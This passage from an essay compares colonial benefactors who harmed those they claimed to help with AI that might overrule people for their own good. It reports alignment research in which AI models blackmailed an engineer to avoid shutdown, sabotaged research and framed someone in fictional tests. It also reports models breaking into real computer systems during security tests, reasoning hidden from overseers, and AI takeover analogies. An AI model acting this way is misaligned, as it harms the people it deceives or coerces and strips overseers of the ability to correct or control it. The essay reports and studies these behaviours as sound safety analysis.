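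Humans train AI and can do so before it has power over them, whereas the Cree had no part in raising Duncan Campbell Scott. AI's training text includes former pupils' testimony, the inquiries' reports and several governments' apologies. It also includes Pratt's speech and Sepúlveda's dialogue, so a model could learn the benefactors' reasoning as well as how others judged it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on whether good values carry over to new situations. It examines a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

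The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

Training on advice worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of that larger amount of data. In the training examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI helped them think it through. The tests put the AI itself in a dilemma, so the training carried over to a rather different situation. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for bad behaviour. Training on situations close to the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

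Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards.

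This is encouraging because it suggests that what a model reads can improve its conduct in situations the text never mentions, especially if the text gives reasons. But an AI wrote these documents at the researchers' request. Ordinary training text may have been part of the problem, since the researchers suspect that the models learned partly from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on what they had previously read about how they should behave. An account of the Carlisle school might similarly teach one model to respect parents' wishes and another to design a better boarding school.

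Kutasov's three main tests also don't measure whether a model will overrule people for their own good, which is what matters here. They cover behavior such as blackmail, which many sincere missionaries would also have refused. The instructions that produced the best of the examples resembling the tests come closest to addressing the question. They told the model to argue openly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Mill drew much the same line between persuasion and compulsion.

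Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that a newer Claude model is much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This may make it harder for people to notice when something has gone wrong and correct it.

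Claude models also broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Officials who took every complaint as a sign of progress also engaged in motivated reasoning.

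Kutasov's results and Lindsey's warning are compatible, because some kinds of training carry over much better than others, and nobody yet knows how well the better kinds will work on far more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would want, but he is still very worried about future models.

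Humans' ability to train AI is still a real advantage, and no colonized people had anything like it with their benefactors. But only a few companies do the training, and most of the people who would live with the result have no say in it.

### Which cases people remember

Governments appoint royal commissions to investigate institutions where something went badly wrong, not children's homes whose residents grew up happily, and historians rely on the records those investigations produce. The cases in this history can therefore show that sincere care sometimes does grave harm, but not how often.

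Suppose, with invented numbers, that sincere benefactors ran 1,000 institutions and 50 of those institutions did grave harm. If inquiries investigated 40 of the harmful institutions and 10 of the others, 80 percent of the institutions they investigated would be harmful, although the true rate was 5 percent. Inquiries would also find 80 percent if 500 institutions had done grave harm and they had still investigated 40 of those and 10 others.

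Writers on AI risk face the same difficulty. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three conquests to suggest how an AI might take over, but grants that one set of cases doesn't prove anything about AI. *Against most AI risk analogies* goes further, arguing that people often choose comparisons for the picture they create. For example, it questions why the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear your face off when it grows up, and not to raising a golden retriever.

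The same question applies to this history. A more cheerful comparison for a slightly kind AI could be Hamilton's campaign against tuberculosis. The post recommends detailed arguments about AI itself instead of analogies, which is good advice where such arguments exist. But a commenter points out that the post's own forecast, a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", also depends on intuition, and that an explicit analogy is at least easier to criticize.

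Selection bias matters less within a single system. Canada's commission examined residential schools across the country, including some that pupils remembered fondly, so its figures don't come only from the worst schools. The Bucharest researchers assigned children at random, so they didn't pick cases to make institutions look bad. Selection bias also can't explain how care went wrong, such as when benefactors counted a refusal as proof that people needed more help.

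The record also leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Former pupils could sue and testify because they and their peoples had survived. The 1837 committee could not call any natives of Newfoundland as witnesses because they had been exterminated.
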